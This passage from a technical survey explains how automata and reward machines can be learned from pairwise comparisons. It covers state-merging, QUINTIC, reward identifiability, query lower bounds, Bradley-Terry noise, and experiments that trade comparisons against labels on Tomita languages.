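Sometimes the learner has only a fixed set of existing comparisons. Rahmani and Fu (2025) study this case in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*. Their automaton assigns each state a rank instead of a reward, and some pairs of ranks may have no order between them. In each comparison in the sample, one sequence is better, the two tie, or they are incomparable.

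Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any automaton with at most a given number of states agrees with a sample of comparisons. No efficient method can therefore find the smallest such automaton for every sample unless P = NP. Their proof reduces from the same problem for labels, which was already known to be hard. Given lists of accepted and rejected sequences, they declare all accepted sequences tied, all rejected sequences tied, and every accepted sequence better than every rejected one. An automaton fits these comparisons exactly when it separates the two lists. REMAP avoids this difficulty because it chooses its queries and can continue making them until the table determines a machine.

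Rahmani and Fu's method works by merging states:

1. Group the sequences that tie, including those that tie only through a chain of other ties, and record which groups are better than which.
2. Build a tree with one state for every prefix of a sequence in the sample. States whose sequences appear in the sample get the rank of their group, and the others have no rank yet.
3. Go through the states from the shortest prefix to the longest, and try to merge each with an earlier one. A merge also forces the states that follow on the same symbol to merge. If this would combine two different ranks, the learner undoes the merge and tries the next state.

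In the three-state example, the learner starts with the 11 sequences ε, a, b, ab, ba, bb, baa, bab, bbb, baab and babb, of which only b and ab earn 1. Merging a with ε forces ab to merge with b. These two tie, so the learner keeps the merge. The state for b cannot merge with ε because their ranks differ. Merging ba with ε forces bab to merge with b, but b ranks higher than bab, so the learner undoes the merge and keeps ba as a third state. Every other prefix can merge into one of these three states.

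This result is guaranteed only if the sample is what Rahmani and Fu call characteristic. They list four conditions for this, which refer to the shortest sequence leading to each state of the true machine.

1. Each of these shortest sequences, and each of them with one more symbol at the end, occurs as a prefix in the sample. This covers every transition.
2. If a shortest sequence and one of these extensions lead to different states, the sample contains both of them followed by some common suffix, and the comparisons show that the results do not tie.
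3. Every state is the endpoint of at least one sequence in the sample.
4. For any two sequences in the sample, the comparisons imply the true relation between them, directly or through a chain. Incomparable sequences must not appear to be ranked or tied.

If the sample meets these conditions, the method finds the smallest correct machine in time polynomial in the size of the sample.

Very few comparisons can be enough if they are well chosen. The 11 sequences above are the ones L* needs with binary search, and ten comparisons make them characteristic: b is better than ε, ab ties with b, and each of the other eight ties with ε. Here ab has to be compared with b because the method does not assume that there are only two ranks. When the ranks form a single line, N sequences need at least N − 1 comparisons to satisfy the fourth condition, because fewer would leave some sequences unconnected to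 the rest.

However, choosing these ten comparisons requires knowing the machine. Rahmani and Fu tested comparisons chosen at random. In their task, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. The best outcome is to pollinate tulips first and then at least one other type. The worst is to pollinate nothing, only daisies or only orchids. Two incomparable outcomes rank between these: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two types starting with daisies or orchids. Rahmani and Fu drew ten random samples of each size and compared every sequence with a third or a half of the others.

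| Sequences in the sample | Characteristic, a third compared | Correct machine, a third compared | Characteristic, half compared | Correct machine, half compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 200 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 300 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 400 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 600 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
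| 700 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

With only ten samples per row, the differences between neighbouring rows mean little, but the advantage of comparing half of the sequences is clear at 200 and 400 sequences. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as the correct machines in the first row show. With 300 or more sequences and a third of them compared, every sample that failed did so only on the fourth condition. The sequences covered all the states and transitions, but the comparisons did not fully connect them.

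These samples require many comparisons. Comparing each of 200 sequences with half of the others takes at least 10,000, and comparing each of 700 with a third of the others takes more than 80,000. As the task is described, the machine has six states, four ranks and three symbols, so an active learner's table would have at most 4 · 6 · 3 = 72 cells. Once the learner has found a sequence with two types that starts with daisies, it can rank any other sequence by comparing it with that one, since the four possible answers correspond to the four ranks. About 72 comparisons would therefore be enough, plus a few equivalence queries and the comparisons needed to process the counterexamples.

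The equivalence queries account for part of the difference, because the active learner finds out from them when its machine is correct. A learner with a fixed sample cannot check whether the sample is characteristic, because the conditions for that refer to the machine it is trying to find. Rahmani and Fu could check only because they had generated the comparisons from a known machine. Their learner must also start over whenever new comparisons arrive, and they leave the choice of informative pairs to future work.

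## Counting comparisons of total reward

REMAP relies on tied sequences having the same final outcome. When the teacher compares total rewards instead, a tie means only that the two sums are equal. In the three-state example, the totals of aab and aba tie, but a learner that therefore treated them as equal entries in its table would build the wrong machine.

### Each answer is an inequality

*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) turns each answer into a condition on the unknown rewards. If r(x) is the reward that the last event of sequence x earns, the total for aba is r(a) + r(ab) + r(aba). The paper's example is a four-state machine with outputs 0, 1, 3 and 5.

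| Sequences | Totals | Answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and ε | 1 and 0 | a is better | r(a) > 0 |
| b and aa | 3 and 2 | b is better | r(b) > r(a) + r(aa) |
| ba and bb | 8 and 8 | tie | r(ba) = r(bb) |

All these conditions are linear because they involve only sums and comparisons of unknown numbers. The rewards for events in both sequences cancel, so the last comparison gives no information about r(b).

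The most useful comparison is often between a sequence and the same sequence without its last event. The last reward is positive if the longer sequence is better, 0 if they tie, and negative if the longer one is worse. When the learner knows that the only reward levels are 0 and 1, this comparison gives the same information as a label. In the three-state example, 13 such comparisons fill the 14-sequence table, the same number as with final outcomes. The sequence bab is still a counterexample, because the first proposal gives it a total of 2 and the true total is 1.

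One comparison per label is therefore enough when there is at most one positive level and one negative level. For ten states, eight symbols and two levels, the limit is still 950 if the teacher returns shortest counterexamples. Every reward before the last is correct in a shortest counterexample, so the error must be in the last one. If the counterexample is longer, the error can be anywhere, and the learner may need an extra comparison for each event to find it.

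With two or more positive levels, knowing that a reward is positive no longer identifies it. Placing each sequence among V levels doesn't work either, because the totals can take far more than V values. If 1,000 sequences all have different totals, merge sort takes up to 8,977 comparisons to rank them, whereas about 2,000 would be enough to place 1,000 final outcomes among five known levels.

### Machines that no comparison can tell apart

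Two different machines can both rank the sequence aa above a. In one machine, every a earns 1 and every b earns 0, so the totals for a and aa are 1 and 2. In the other, the first a earns 1, every later a earns 2, and every b earns 0, so the totals are 1 and 3.

Comparing other sequences doesn't help, because both machines rank every sequence by its number of a's. But the smallest Moore machine has two states in one case and four in the other, so comparisons of total reward may not determine even n, whereas comparisons of final outcomes determine all the states and transitions.

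*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies which changes to a reward function leave such rankings unchanged. One is multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Another is potential shaping, which assigns each state a number called its potential. An agent gains a state's potential when it enters and loses it when it leaves, so most of these gains and losses cancel.

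In the coffee task, for example, the state "has coffee" could have a potential of 0.5 and all other states 0. Picking up coffee then earns 0.5, and delivering it earns 0.5 instead of 1. Breaking a decoration while carrying coffee gives a reward of -0.5. Every episode that ends in a delivery or a breakage has the same total as before. The total is different only if the episode stops while the agent is holding the coffee.

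Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping can't be detected from rankings of complete trajectories (records of the agent's states and actions) if all the initial states have the same potential. Their proof covers infinite trajectories in which later rewards count for less. Shaping can be detected by comparing fragments of trajectories. Apart from changes to impossible transitions, a change to the reward function can then go undetected only if it keeps the rewards in the same order and leaves rewards of 0 at 0.

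That result assumes that the teacher can judge a single step by itself. A learner that doesn't yet know the automaton shows sequences from the beginning, so the second a always comes with the first. The result therefore doesn't rule out the pair of machines above, even though only one of them gives equal rewards to the first and second a.

Comparing gambles can separate the two machines. Suppose the teacher compares getting a for certain with a coin flip between aa and nothing. Both options average 1 in the machine that always gives a reward of 1, but the coin flip averages 1.5 in the other. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of this kind between complete trajectories determine the rewards up to potential shaping and a positive scale factor, except for transitions that the agent can never reach. They also note that noiseless comparisons without gambles may not be enough to find the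 best behaviour when outcomes are uncertain, as in the choice between gold and platinum.

A teacher could also state a ratio directly. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) treats all feedback as constraints on the reward function, including statements such as "this step earns 80% of that trajectory's total". In the example, "aa earns three times as much as a" would settle the matter. But the teacher would have to make numerical judgments, which comparisons are meant to avoid.

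### How QUINTIC works

QUINTIC, the method of Hsiung and colleagues, is an extension of REMAP that guesses the equalities it cannot establish. The learner has to know in advance how the teacher combines rewards:

| Rule | Value of a sequence after one more event |
|---|---|
| Sum | old value + new reward |
| Discounted sum | old value + γ^i · new reward, for event number i |
| Product | old value · new reward |
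| Final outcome | new reward |

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The product rule requires positive rewards and starts from 1, while both kinds of sum start from 0.

To match rows in its table, QUINTIC has to decide whether two entries, r(x) and r(y), are equal. Each entry is the difference between two totals, one for the full sequence and one for the sequence shortened by its last event. For ordinary sums, QUINTIC's rules use only the information in four comparisons: x with y, x with its shortened version, y with its shortened version, and the two shortened versions with each other.

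If r(x) is positive and r(y) is not, r(x) is larger. It is also larger if x has a lower total than y before the last event but a higher total after it. These rules don't determine how the rewards compare when one sequence has the higher total both before and after the last event and the two rewards have the same sign. For example, aa has a higher total than a both before and after the last event, and both last events have positive rewards, so r(aa) could be smaller than r(a), equal to it or larger.

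These rules can confirm that two rewards are equal only if both are 0 or the sequences tie in total reward both before and after their last events. The rules therefore leave equalities undecided when a machine gives the same positive reward several times in a row. This problem is much smaller in a task that gives a nonzero reward only once, because most rewards are 0.

Products follow the same rules with 1 in place of 0, because a factor above 1 improves the sequence and a factor below 1 makes it worse. The rules decide fewer cases for discounted sums. If x and y have different lengths, their last rewards have different weights, so the rules can use only the signs of those rewards and can confirm that they are equal only if both are 0.

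QUINTIC deals with the undecided pairs as follows:

1. Fill the table, ask for comparisons, and apply the rules to every pair of entries.
2. Use a constraint solver to guess the undecided equalities. The guess must satisfy every inequality so far, and the solver makes as many pairs equal as it can, because equal entries tend to give fewer states.
3. Check that the table is closed and consistent. If it needs more rows or columns, add them and return to step 1, keeping the earlier guesses.
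4. Propose the automata that fit the guesses, one at a time, until the teacher accepts one or none are left.
5. If none are left, undo the latest guess, add the counterexamples and their prefixes to the table, and continue.

A wrong guess could lead to an endless series of larger tables. QUINTIC therefore limits the number of guesses in a row and raises the limit by one only when every series of guesses within that limit has failed.

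For the machine in which the first a earns 1 and later a's earn 2, suppose the learner knows that the possible reward levels are 0, 1 and 2. It guesses that r(a) and r(aa) are equal and proposes a machine in which every a earns 1. The teacher returns aa. With strong feedback, the learner learns that the total is 3, and it can reject the guess because no two equal levels add up to 3. With weak feedback, it learns only that the total isn't 2, so it has to propose a machine in which every a earns 2 before it can reject the guess.

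Strong feedback is not always this useful, because a total gives only the sum of the rewards. In the four-state example, a total of 8 for ba could mean a reward of 3 then 5, or 5 then 3. In the experiments of Hsiung and colleagues, strong feedback did not necessarily reduce the number of guesses, although the solver tended to finish sooner.

Hsiung and colleagues prove that QUINTIC's search covers all automata and ends with the smallest one that gives every sequence its correct value. They do not bound the number of comparisons or equivalence queries. Such a bound would have to account for wrong guesses, which enlarge the table and lead to more comparisons. If ten entries could each have any of three positive levels, they would have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, though the inequalities usually exclude many.

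In tests, QUINTIC learned all 25 target machines under each of the four rules. On average, it made at least as many comparisons as REMAP did for final outcomes. One reason is that it must store every prefix of each suffix to calculate totals, which makes the table larger. When Hsiung and colleagues removed the limit on consecutive guesses, QUINTIC still learned every machine with sums, but it never finished learning some of them with products.

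### Rewards that do not depend on history

Lower bounds are available for a simpler problem. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) considers an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The reward at each step depends on the state, the action and the step number, but not on earlier events. The learner can show the teacher any two trajectories and tries to find a reward function that ranks all trajectories correctly. The teacher compares total rewards without error but can't declare a tie.

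The following table gives the results for ten states, four actions and ten steps, so there are SA = 40 combinations of state and action.

| Quantity | Formula | S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown rewards | HSA | 400 |
| Comparisons chosen in advance, at least | HSA(SA − 1)/2 | 7,800 |
| Comparisons chosen adaptively, order of growth | HSA log₂(SA) | about 2,130 |

Both bounds come from sorting. If two trajectories differ only at step 3, the one with the higher reward at step 3 is better. So to rank all trajectories correctly, the learner must at least rank the 40 combinations at each step.

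A learner that chooses every comparison in advance has to include all 780 pairs at each step, because any two combinations might be neighbours in the true ranking, and then no chain of other answers reveals their order. Comparisons that also change other steps may not help, because the difference between the two neighbours could be much smaller than every other difference.

An adaptive learner can use earlier answers to skip comparisons. If x is better than y and y is better than z, it doesn't need to compare x with z. There are 40! possible rankings at each step, so ten steps require at least 1,592 yes-or-no answers (10 · log₂(40!), rounded up). Merge sort needs at most 177 comparisons per step, or 1,770 in total. The figure of 2,130 is therefore only a guide to the growth rate.

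These numbers also assume that all 40 rewards at a step can be different. If there were only two reward levels and the teacher could declare ties, comparing one combination with each of the other 39 would be enough to rank them. Ranking them at all ten steps would take 390 comparisons.

Ranking the rewards at each step separately is necessary but not sufficient to rank total rewards. Suppose an agent can earn 0 or 1 at the first step, and 0 or some positive reward r at the second. The learner cannot tell from these rankings whether earning 1 and then 0 is better than earning 0 and then r. That depends on whether r is less than 1, so the learner needs another comparison.

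With two steps, this is the known problem of sorting all the sums of one number from each of two lists. Kane, Lovett and Moran (2017), in *Near-optimal linear decision trees for k-SUM and related problems*, cite Michael Fredman's proof that this requires on the order of n² comparisons of sums when each list has n numbers. Here each list has SA numbers, so even an adaptive learner needs on the order of (SA)² comparisons. This grows at the same rate as the bound for comparisons chosen in advance and is well above SA log₂(SA).

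Kane and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons to order n log² n by also comparing differences between sums. The teacher would have to answer questions such as "Is x better than y by more than z is better than w?" Each question involves four trajectories, which may be too many for a person to compare reliably.

### What happens with too few comparisons

Drago and colleagues also prove that leaving out even one necessary comparison can cause the largest possible error. Suppose the learner has a set of comparisons that is just sufficient, and one of them is between trajectories x and y. Without that comparison, the remaining answers may be consistent with either order of x and y. In the worst case, one possible reward function assigns nearly all the reward to x and another assigns nearly all of it to y, so the distance between them approaches R_max, the largest reward allowed.

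This measure is based on the worst reward function that still fits the answers, so the guarantee doesn't improve gradually. In some environments, a learner that has made 99% of the necessary comparisons may have no better guarantee than one that has made half of them. In many other environments, the missing comparison would matter little. The theorem shows only that the learner can't assume that without knowing more about the rewards.

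Drago and colleagues require the learned reward function to be accurate for every state and action, so that it can be reused if the environment changes. They note that learning good behaviour in a single environment requires accuracy only where the agent goes, and usually takes fewer comparisons.

### What Bradley-Terry answers add

People sometimes choose the sequence with the lower total reward, particularly when the two totals are close. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that the teacher chooses x over y as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the total reward of x minus that of y. The teacher therefore picks x more often as d increases.

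How often the teacher prefers one option depends on the size of the difference in reward, which noiseless comparisons don't reveal. If gold has a reward of 1, the teacher prefers platinum 52% of the time when platinum's reward is 1.1, and 88% of the time when it is 3. A learner that knew these probabilities exactly could calculate the differences in reward. Drago and colleagues show that it would need only H(SA − 1) comparisons, or 390 in the example, because SA − 1 differences link all the combinations at each step.

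In practice, the learner has to estimate each probability from repeated answers. The limit that Drago and colleagues prove for their method is of order

S⁴A⁴H · ln(1/δ) / (ε²v²),

where ε is the allowed error and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The quantity v is the smallest value of p(1 − p) in the best possible set of comparisons, where p is the probability that the teacher picks a particular one of the two trajectories. In the example, S⁴A⁴H alone is 25.6 million. This is an upper limit from a worst-case analysis, and in simulations with up to seven states and seven actions, the errors were much smaller than ε.

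Under this model, the most useful comparisons are between trajectories with similar total reward. If the totals differ by 5, the teacher picks the better trajectory 99.3% of the time, and the learner needs many answers to distinguish that rate from, for example, 99.6%. By the formula, a set containing such a comparison needs about 1,400 times as many answers as a set in which every choice is near 50%. The method therefore looks for a chain in which each combination of state and action is compared with one of similar reward.

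Drago and colleagues suspect that this preference for close comparisons results from a limitation of the model. Skalse and colleagues caution that the extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, if a teacher makes mistakes because they are distracted, the error rate may be only weakly related to the difference in reward.

### When rewards can depend on the whole history

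Drago and colleagues restrict the rewards in this way because otherwise the number of comparisons becomes unmanageable. There are (SA)^H possible trajectories. If the teacher's preferences can depend on the history in any way, knowing the value of one trajectory doesn't help predict the value of another. A trajectory that never appears in a comparison could be the best or the worst, so every trajectory must appear at least once.

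Ten states, four actions and ten steps give 40¹⁰ trajectories, or about 10¹⁶. Each comparison covers two trajectories, so the learner needs at least 5 · 10¹⁵ comparisons. Drago and colleagues suggest approximating such preferences with a reward function that ignores history, which they say reduces performance only slightly. In the coffee task, however, that function would have to give the same reward for entering the office at step 8 whether or not the agent had coffee.

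A finite automaton avoids this choice. Its rewards can depend on history, but only through its n states. If two histories lead to the same state, every continuation earns the same additional reward after both. The learner can therefore predict the total rewards of trajectories it has never shown the teacher. The number of possible automata depends on n, k and V, but not on H.

However, limiting n is not always enough. If each of the 40 combinations of state and action is a symbol, a secret code of ten symbols needs only 12 states, but finding it with comparisons alone may still take about 5 · 10¹⁵ of them. Avoiding such a large number of comparisons therefore requires either a machine with few states or a teacher who returns counterexamples.

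### Why the lower bound does not scale with n

The bounds of Drago and colleagues might apply to automata if each combination of grid position and automaton state counts as one state. The reward then no longer depends on history, and the environment has nS states instead of S. For the four-state coffee machine on a grid of ten squares, SA becomes 160. The formulas give 127,200 comparisons chosen in advance, or about 11,700 chosen adaptively.

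But these lower bounds do not apply to learning the automaton. The proofs allow a different reward for every state, action and step, which in this case means 1,600 independent numbers. The coffee machine gives a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else, wherever the squares are and whenever the agent reaches them. A lower bound for a large class of reward functions need not hold for a small part of that class, which may be much easier to learn.

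The coffee machine's table has at most 160 cells, and filling it takes at most one comparison per cell. But this method also relies on equivalence queries, which the learners that Drago and colleagues study do not have.

The difference increases with the size of the grid. With 1,000 squares, even the original bound for rewards without memory rises to about 80 million comparisons chosen in advance. The coffee machine still has four states and nine symbols, so its table stays the same size. This assumes the learner knows which squares count as "coffee", "office" and so on. If it had to treat every combination of square and action as a separate symbol, k would be 4,000 and the table could have 64,016 cells.

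Reward machines are designed to take advantage of this. *FORM* (2025), a method for learning them, assumes that there are far fewer possible sets of events than environment states. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) describes an agent that learns by acting, and that learns how its environment works separately from the state of the reward machine. When it knew the machine in advance, it needed about 100 times fewer steps in the environment than the best earlier methods, and in one case about 1,000 times fewer. It needs fewer steps for the same reason that a learner can ask a teacher fewer questions: what it learns about a grid square applies in every state of the machine.

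Drago and colleagues also assume that the learner knows which state each step of a trajectory is in. A learner of automata can see the grid position but not the automaton's state, and it has to work out the transitions from the answers. The bound for nS states therefore leaves out the transitions, which the learner needs to find, while counting many rewards that it doesn't need to find separately.

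## Combining comparisons with yes-or-no labels

REMAP needs only about one comparison for each label that L* needs, because its teacher's ranking consists of exactly the reward levels. A real teacher's ranking may be finer than the reward levels, or may leave some pairs unordered. The method that Shah and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference on neuro-symbolic systems allows both, and uses labels to resolve what the comparisons don't determine. Their experiments measure how many comparisons it takes to replace one label.

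### What each answer rules out

The method learns automata with two outputs, acceptable and unacceptable. It assumes that the teacher's ranking respects membership, so an unacceptable sequence never ties with an acceptable one or ranks above it. Each answer leaves the following combinations of labels possible:

| Answer | Both acceptable | Only y acceptable | Only x acceptable | Neither acceptable |
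|---|---|---|---|---|
| y is better | possible | possible | ruled out | possible |
| tie | possible | ruled out | ruled out | possible |
| incomparable | possible | possible | possible | possible |

No answer to a comparison rules out that both sequences are acceptable or that neither is. The learner therefore needs a known unacceptable sequence to rule out the automaton that accepts everything, and a known acceptable sequence to rule out the one that accepts nothing. If the teacher answers equivalence queries, counterexamples can provide these sequences. Otherwise the learner has to ask for labels.

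How much a comparison helps also depends on the automata it has to separate. Suppose one candidate automaton accepts sequences that end in a, and another accepts sequences that end in b. Comparing a with b eliminates at least one of these candidates unless the teacher says "incomparable", and a tie eliminates both.

Two candidates are harder to separate with comparisons if one accepts everything the other does and more. In the three-state example, one candidate might accept every sequence that ends in b, including bb, which the true machine rejects. The learner could ask the teacher to compare bb with aaa, which both machines reject. If the teacher calls them equal or prefers aaa, that candidate is wrong. But a teacher who thinks bb came closer to success will prefer bb, and that answer fits both machines. A yes-or-no label for bb would rule out the candidate.

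### Generating the candidates

The learner finds automata that fit the answers so far by using a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that meet a set of conditions. In *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*, Heule and Verwer translated the search for an automaton that fits labelled sequences into such conditions. Shah and colleagues add conditions for comparisons.

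The translation fixes the number of states and assigns one of them to every prefix of every sequence in the data. If two prefixes share a state, they must also share one after the same next symbol. The variable x_{v,i} is true if sequence v leads to state i, and z_i is true if state i accepts. When the teacher prefers v to w, the solver gets the condition

(x_{w,j} and x_{v,i}) implies (z_j implies z_i)

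for every pair of states i and j. In other words, if w ends in an accepting state, so must v. With three states this makes nine conditions, of which the three with i = j are always true. A tie adds the same conditions in the other direction.

Each solution describes one automaton, but the same automaton could appear many times with its states numbered differently, up to 120 times for six states even if the initial state's number is fixed. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016) prevents this by requiring the states to be numbered in the order a systematic search reaches them. The Python library *dfa-identify*, which uses these translations, can list all the smallest automata that fit a set of labels. Shah and colleagues' learner also looks for the smallest automaton that fits, and it relies on equivalence queries to confirm the result.

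The solver also helps when the teacher makes a mistake. Suppose the teacher accepts b, says that ab ties with b, and then rejects ab. No automaton fits all three answers, and the solver can report which answers conflict. The learner drops all three and continues, so it loses two correct answers along with the wrong one. When Shah and colleagues introduced errors into the answers for one three-state language, the number of queries rose with the error rate.

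### Choosing the next query

There are 2,047 sequences of up to ten symbols over a two-symbol alphabet, so the learner has about 2.1 million possible labels and comparisons to choose from at each step. Planning several steps ahead is out of the question. The learner instead considers one label and one comparison at a time:

1. It takes two candidate automata and a set of two to four sequences that tells them apart.
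2. From this set, it picks the sequence whose label would leave the fewest candidates in the worst case, and the pair whose comparison would do the same.
3. It estimates a loss for each of the two queries, which is the query's price divided by the higher of the two prices, times the fraction of candidates that would remain.
4. It chooses one of the two queries at random, with a higher probability for the one with the lower loss.

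There are two ways to estimate the loss. The pessimistic estimate assumes the teacher will give the least helpful answer other than "incomparable", which never helps. The historical estimate averages the losses from earlier queries of the same kind. A bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, picks which estimate to follow based on how well each has done so far. The historical estimate is meant to steer the learner toward labels if the teacher keeps answering "incomparable".

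However, the loss formula can favour useless comparisons. Suppose a label costs eight times as much as a comparison. A label that eliminates half the candidates then has a loss of 0.5, while a comparison that eliminates none has a loss of 0.125. A label would have to eliminate seven eighths of the candidates to match the comparison's loss.

Dividing the information gained by the effort a query takes would avoid this problem, because a useless comparison would score zero. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) choose queries this way when training classifiers with rankings and selections. When classifying words by sentiment, this reduced learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone, but they did not study automata.

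### The robot task

In the main experiment, a robot moves over coloured tiles. It must avoid red tiles (lava) and reach a yellow one (a recharging point). If it gets wet on a blue tile, it must visit a brown tile (a dryer) before going to a yellow one. The robot knows the rule about red and yellow tiles from the start but has to learn the rule about drying off.

The teacher was a program with a randomly generated ranking that was consistent with membership and left about a tenth of pairs incomparable. For each wrong proposal, it returned a random sequence on which the proposal and the true automaton disagreed. Shah and colleagues counted each comparison as 1 unit and tried counting each label as 1, 2, 4 and 8 units.

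As the price of a label rose, the learner used fewer labels but asked more questions in total. Each time the price doubled, it requested an average of 2.03 more comparisons for every label it dropped. A version of L* with a discrimination tree needed 11 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries, not counting those that the robot could answer from the rule it already knew. At a label price of 4, the combined learner needed fewer than 11 labels and also 2 equivalence queries.

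In a second experiment, the learner had to find two thresholds rather than an automaton, such as how long a passenger is willing to travel and how close the car may come to others. About 2.4 comparisons replaced one label, which is similar to the earlier rate. When labels took little effort, though, adding comparisons sometimes increased the number of labels. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to the learner planning only one step ahead and partly to settings they had tuned for labels that take more effort.

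### Seven small languages

The Tomita languages are seven sets of binary sequences that researchers often use to test automata learners. *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) lists how many states each one requires. Shah and colleagues ran their learner 20 times on each language. The table shows the average number of queries with labels alone and with a label weight of 8, along with the resulting exchange rate.

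| Acceptable sequences | States | Labels alone | Labels at price 8 | Comparisons at price 8 | Comparisons per label saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only 1s | 2 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| 2: repetitions of 10 | 3 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 2.3 |
| 3: no odd run of 1s followed by an odd run of 0s | 5 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 3.5 |
| 4: no 000 | 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 8.6 |
| 5: even numbers of 0s and of 1s | 4 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
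| 6: numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| 7: 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s (any may be missing) | 5 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 12.1 |

The learner uses 9.1 comparisons to save 7.2 labels in language 5, 84.3 to save 9.8 in language 4, and 78.7 to save 6.5 in language 7. The number of comparisons per label saved is uncertain for language 1 because the learner saves only 0.6 labels there. Judging by the variation between runs, it could be anywhere from about 4 to 16.

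### Why the exchange rate varies

The number of states doesn't explain the differences, since languages 4 and 5 both have four. Absorbing states, which an automaton can never leave, don't explain them either. Wang and colleagues point out that only languages 5 and 6 have none, but language 2 has one and a lower rate than language 6. The balance between acceptable and unacceptable sequences also doesn't explain the differences. Wang and colleagues put languages 2 and 7 in the same class because acceptable sequences are very rare in both, yet their rates are 2.3 and 12.1.

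The teacher's ranking, which Shah and colleagues designed by hand for these languages, fits the pattern better. Between two unacceptable sequences, the teacher prefers the one that takes longer to reach a state from which it can't recover. If neither reaches such a state, the teacher prefers the one that stays acceptable for longer. To compare two acceptable sequences, the teacher adds 00, 01, 10 and 11 to each and prefers the one that remains acceptable more often.

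Languages 1, 2, 5 and 6 have only one accepting state, so all their acceptable sequences tie. The same rule produces two ranks of acceptable sequences in language 3 and three in languages 4 and 7. In language 4, for example, a sequence that ends in 1 stays acceptable with all four additions, one that ends in a single 0 with three, and one that ends in 00 with two. More ranks mean fewer ties, and a tie rules out two combinations of labels, whereas a strict answer rules out only one. Languages 4 and 7 have the two highest rates, but seven languages are too few to establish the cause.

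Some of the extra comparisons probably also come from the learner itself, since a total ranking, with no incomparable pairs, allows a simpler method. In that method, the learner keeps two reference sequences, the worst one known to be acceptable and the best one known to be unacceptable. It first compares each new sequence with the unacceptable reference. If the new sequence is no better, it is unacceptable. Otherwise the learner compares it with the acceptable reference, and if it is at least as good, it is acceptable. The learner needs a label only if the new sequence falls between the two.

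For the 14 sequences in the three-state example, of which two are acceptable, the costs depend on how fine the ranking is:

- If the ranking has only two ranks, the learner needs 14 comparisons and 2 labels. It saves 12 labels, at a rate of 1.2 comparisons each.
- If all 14 sequences have different ranks and arrive in random order, the learner needs about 15 comparisons and 4.6 labels on average. It saves 9.4 labels, at a rate of 1.6.

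So even a very fine ranking need not take 8 or 12 comparisons per label. Shah and colleagues suggest letting L* pick the sequences to label, and the two reference sequences would be easy to add to such a learner.

Research on other classifiers also suggests that the method matters. In *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) sort examples by comparison and then use labels to find the cutoff. The number of labels needed no longer depends on the classifier's complexity. The total number of queries falls under one of their two models of noisy labels and stays about the same under the other.

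Comparisons can sometimes save far more queries. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) consider n points in a plane that a straight line divides into two classes. A learner that can only ask for labels needs to ask about essentially all n points in the worst case. If it can also ask which of two points is closer to the line, it needs only on the order of log n queries. This advantage disappears in three dimensions unless the points meet extra conditions, and there is no comparable result for automata.

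### Larger automata

To see how the counts grow, Shah and colleagues generalized language 4 to forbid runs of more than one, two, three or four 0s, which takes three to six states. The four-state results are the same as those for language 4 above.

| States | Labels, price 1 | Comparisons, price 1 | Labels, price 8 | Comparisons, price 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 34.1 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 84.3 |
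| 5 | 23.3 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 147.2 |
| 6 | 32.4 | 34.6 | 23.6 | 218.6 |

From three to six states, the number of labels at price 1 grows by a factor of 4.4, close to the factor of 4 implied by the n² in the bounds for L*. The number of comparisons at price 8 grows by a factor of 6.4, from 34.1 to 218.6. Raising the price from 1 to 8 removes 2.2 labels from the three-state sessions and adds 14 comparisons for each label removed. In the six-state sessions, it removes 8.8 labels and adds 21 comparisons for each.

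The counts grow much more slowly in a second family, where there is only one symbol and a sequence is acceptable if its length is a multiple of the number of states.

| States | Labels, price 8 | Comparisons, price 8 | Equivalence queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 10.9 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 17.8 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 11.3 | 31.4 | 22.6 |

A 40-state automaton takes fewer labels and far fewer comparisons than the six-state automaton in the first family. One reason is that there are far fewer candidates. With one symbol, an automaton is a path that ends in a loop, so there are at most 5 · 2⁵ = 160 automata with exactly five states, compared with millions for two symbols. The other reason is that the learner gets most of its information from counterexamples. For five states, it uses more equivalence queries than labels and comparisons combined.

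The effort formula leaves out equivalence queries, so it understates the work these sessions would take a person. The number of equivalence queries stayed the same whatever weight the formula gave a label, so comparisons didn't reduce this part of the work.

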